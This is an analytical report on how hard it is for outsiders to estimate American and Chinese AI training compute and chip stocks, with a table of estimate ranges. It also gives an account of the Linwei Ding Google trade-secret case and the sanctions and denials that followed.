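The same analyst would learn almost nothing about the models that OpenAI trains at Abilene. In 2020 OpenAI published the size of GPT-3 and the number of tokens it was trained on, but it withheld both for GPT-4 in 2023. The leading American laboratories now generally keep parameter counts, token counts and training compute secret, so outsiders can't use the calculation that works for DeepSeek-V3.

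An outsider can instead start from the hardware, but has to guess what share of a site's chips one run used, for how long, and how efficiently. If a run used between a tenth and all of Abilene's chips for one to four months, at 15% to 35% of their peak 8-bit speed, its training compute could be anywhere from about 8 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^27 FLOP. The highest estimate is more than 90 times the lowest, even though the site is unusually well documented and its user is known.

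At many other sites, the user is also secret. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its from Google and Amazon, but these suppliers serve other customers too. Epoch AI notes that even after a perfect analysis of a building, outsiders sometimes don't know who uses it or how much of it they use. Thermal images might show that the computers are busy, but not whether they are training a model or answering users.

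Guessing a model's size from its behavior is unreliable too. Early guesses at Kimi K3's active parameters were far too low, as the weights showed when Moonshot released them. Outsiders can't check their guesses about most closed American models this way, because the developers don't release the weights. They also can't search unpublished weights for traces of the chips used in training, as Will DePue did with DeepSeek's published ones.

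Spending gives a rough idea of the share of compute that goes into final training runs. But Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI, 9.6% in 2024, is an average over a year's models and can't be used to work out how much any one model used. Any outside estimate for a closed model from 2025 or 2026 must rely on assumptions to fill the same gaps, so a single figure without a range deserves little trust.

Outsiders know which computer the developer used for some large training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* identified about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs known in March 2025. The largest system it found was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips. No model trained there by that date could have used more chips than that, so outsiders can put an upper limit on its training compute without knowing the exact figure.

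### How large the asymmetry is

The table compares the widths of several estimates to test whether America's chips are visible and its training runs hidden, while the reverse is true in China. The range for the Kimi K3 training run comes from other models' token counts, and the range for the Abilene run comes from the assumptions above. Neither range is a 90% interval.

| Quantity | Range | Top ÷ bottom |
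|---|---|---|
| Google's TPUs, end of 2025 | 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e | 1.5 |
| Compute that OpenAI was using, end of 2025 | 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e | 1.8 |
| Chips inside China, end of 2025 | 1.4 to 3.2 million H100e | 2.3 |
| Kimi K3's training compute | 0.9 to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.3 |
| One training run at Abilene, late 2026 | 0.08 to 7.3 × 10^27 FLOP | about 90 |

The idea holds up well for training runs. Even for K3, whose developer withheld the token count, the range of estimates is far narrower than for an unknown run at Abilene. For DeepSeek-V3, outsiders have a single figure and a way to check it.

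The uncertainty interval for the national stock of chips inside China is only somewhat wider than the intervals for Google and OpenAI. The American intervals may also be too narrow, as Epoch AI's large overestimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips suggests, so the real difference may be smaller.

The gap is much wider for individual companies and sites. Outsiders can estimate how many chips Google owns and locate many of the largest American clusters. They can't do the same for ByteDance, whose rented chips may be spread over several countries. Epoch AI's database had only three Chinese sites when Globaia mapped it.

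Some American developers disclose enough for outsiders to estimate their training compute. Meta released the weights of Llama 3 70B and said it trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, so anyone in China can calculate that training took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Chinese models with unreleased weights are as hard to assess as closed American ones. DeepSeek disclosed less about V4 than about V3, and if other Chinese developers do the same, their training runs will also become harder to assess.

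### Chinese statements about American compute

Outsiders know much more about what China could learn from public records than about what it has learned, because Chinese intelligence agencies keep their assessments secret and open databases don't show who has used them. Chinese companies and officials do make public comparisons with the United States, and outsiders can test some of these comparisons.

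Reported remarks to investors by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, imply that a leading American developer has the equivalent of about 400,000 Nvidia H-series chips. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is more than four times as high.

Liang may have meant only the chips used for research and training, or had a smaller company in mind. The number also comes from a leaked transcript and could be wrong. But if he meant OpenAI's total, he badly underestimated it, even though OpenAI had published its power capacity.

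Official Chinese reports rank China second in the world in AI computing capacity, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* did. The ranking implies that Chinese officials have some estimate of the American total, but even a rough estimate would give the right order when the United States has several times as much compute as China. Their estimate of the size of the gap would be a better test of how much they know.

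A Chinese study that compared Chinese and American computing power in 32-bit operations would greatly understate the American lead, even if it counted every chip correctly. In the 32-bit format, which China's industry ministry used until 2024, an H20 has about 65% of an H100's speed, so China's 1.5 million H20s would equal almost 1 million H100s. In the formats that developers use for training, they equal only about 224,000 H100s.

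### The Linwei Ding case

Developers' own files contain the facts missing from public records, so theft by employees matters. The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, shows what one employee was able to take.

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs AI chips in its data centers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He copied text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Investigators later found more than 1,000 files in the account.

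Prosecutors grouped the trade secrets into seven categories:

- the internal specifications of the TPU chip
- the design and performance of complete TPU systems
- the software that manages TPUs
- the design and performance of Google's GPU systems
- the software that lets GPUs communicate and divides work among them
- a chip on Google's SmartNIC, a card that speeds up data transfers between machines
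- the networking software for that card

The government identified 105 of the documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. They would help someone trying to make thousands of chips work together, which is one of the hardest parts of training on Chinese hardware. None of the categories covers the number of chips Google owned or the size of its training runs, though individual documents may have included those figures. Judging by the descriptions of the files, Epoch AI's public estimate of Google's total chip stock would probably be more useful to a Chinese analyst than anything on that subject in the stolen material.

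While still at Google, Ding founded a company in Shanghai called Zhisuan. A document he circulated there in November 2023 mentioned experience with Google's "ten-thousand-card" computing platform and proposed to "replicate and upgrade it". Google noticed a new upload that December and questioned him. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything but did not mention the earlier files. Later that month Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, and it found the earlier files. Building cameras had also recorded a colleague scanning Ding's badge while Ding was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

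In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the defendant knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* said the evidence showed that he meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* reported that his lawyer told the jury Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files.

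On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that he knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's ruling that nothing at trial suggested Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets, only that he had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

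On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reported that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low for a "systematic and brazen" theft. Both sides have appealed. Ding is challenging his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department wants the espionage counts restored.

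The case shows that an employee could copy a large amount of material about Google's AI computers over many months, but not that the Chinese government received any of it or that a Chinese company built anything with it.

### Accusations and replies

American officials have continued to treat the case as a threat to national security. After the verdict, but before the judge threw out the espionage convictions, an FBI official said that the theft of AI technology for China's benefit threatened America's "technological edge".

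On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the Chinese start-up program MiraclePlus and on three companies linked to it. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denied investing. Prosecutors had described a signed agreement that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan. Both accounts could be true if the affiliate never paid, or if MiraclePlus doesn't count the affiliate's investment as its own.

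Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and threatened unspecified countermeasures. The ministry said China's progress in AI came from long-term research and investment and had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, a general denial that doesn't address what happened to Ding's files.

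Anthropic claims that MiniMax extracted training data from its Claude models. If this is true, MiniMax learned a great deal about how Claude answers questions, but the answers alone wouldn't show how many parameters Claude has or how much compute Anthropic used to train it.
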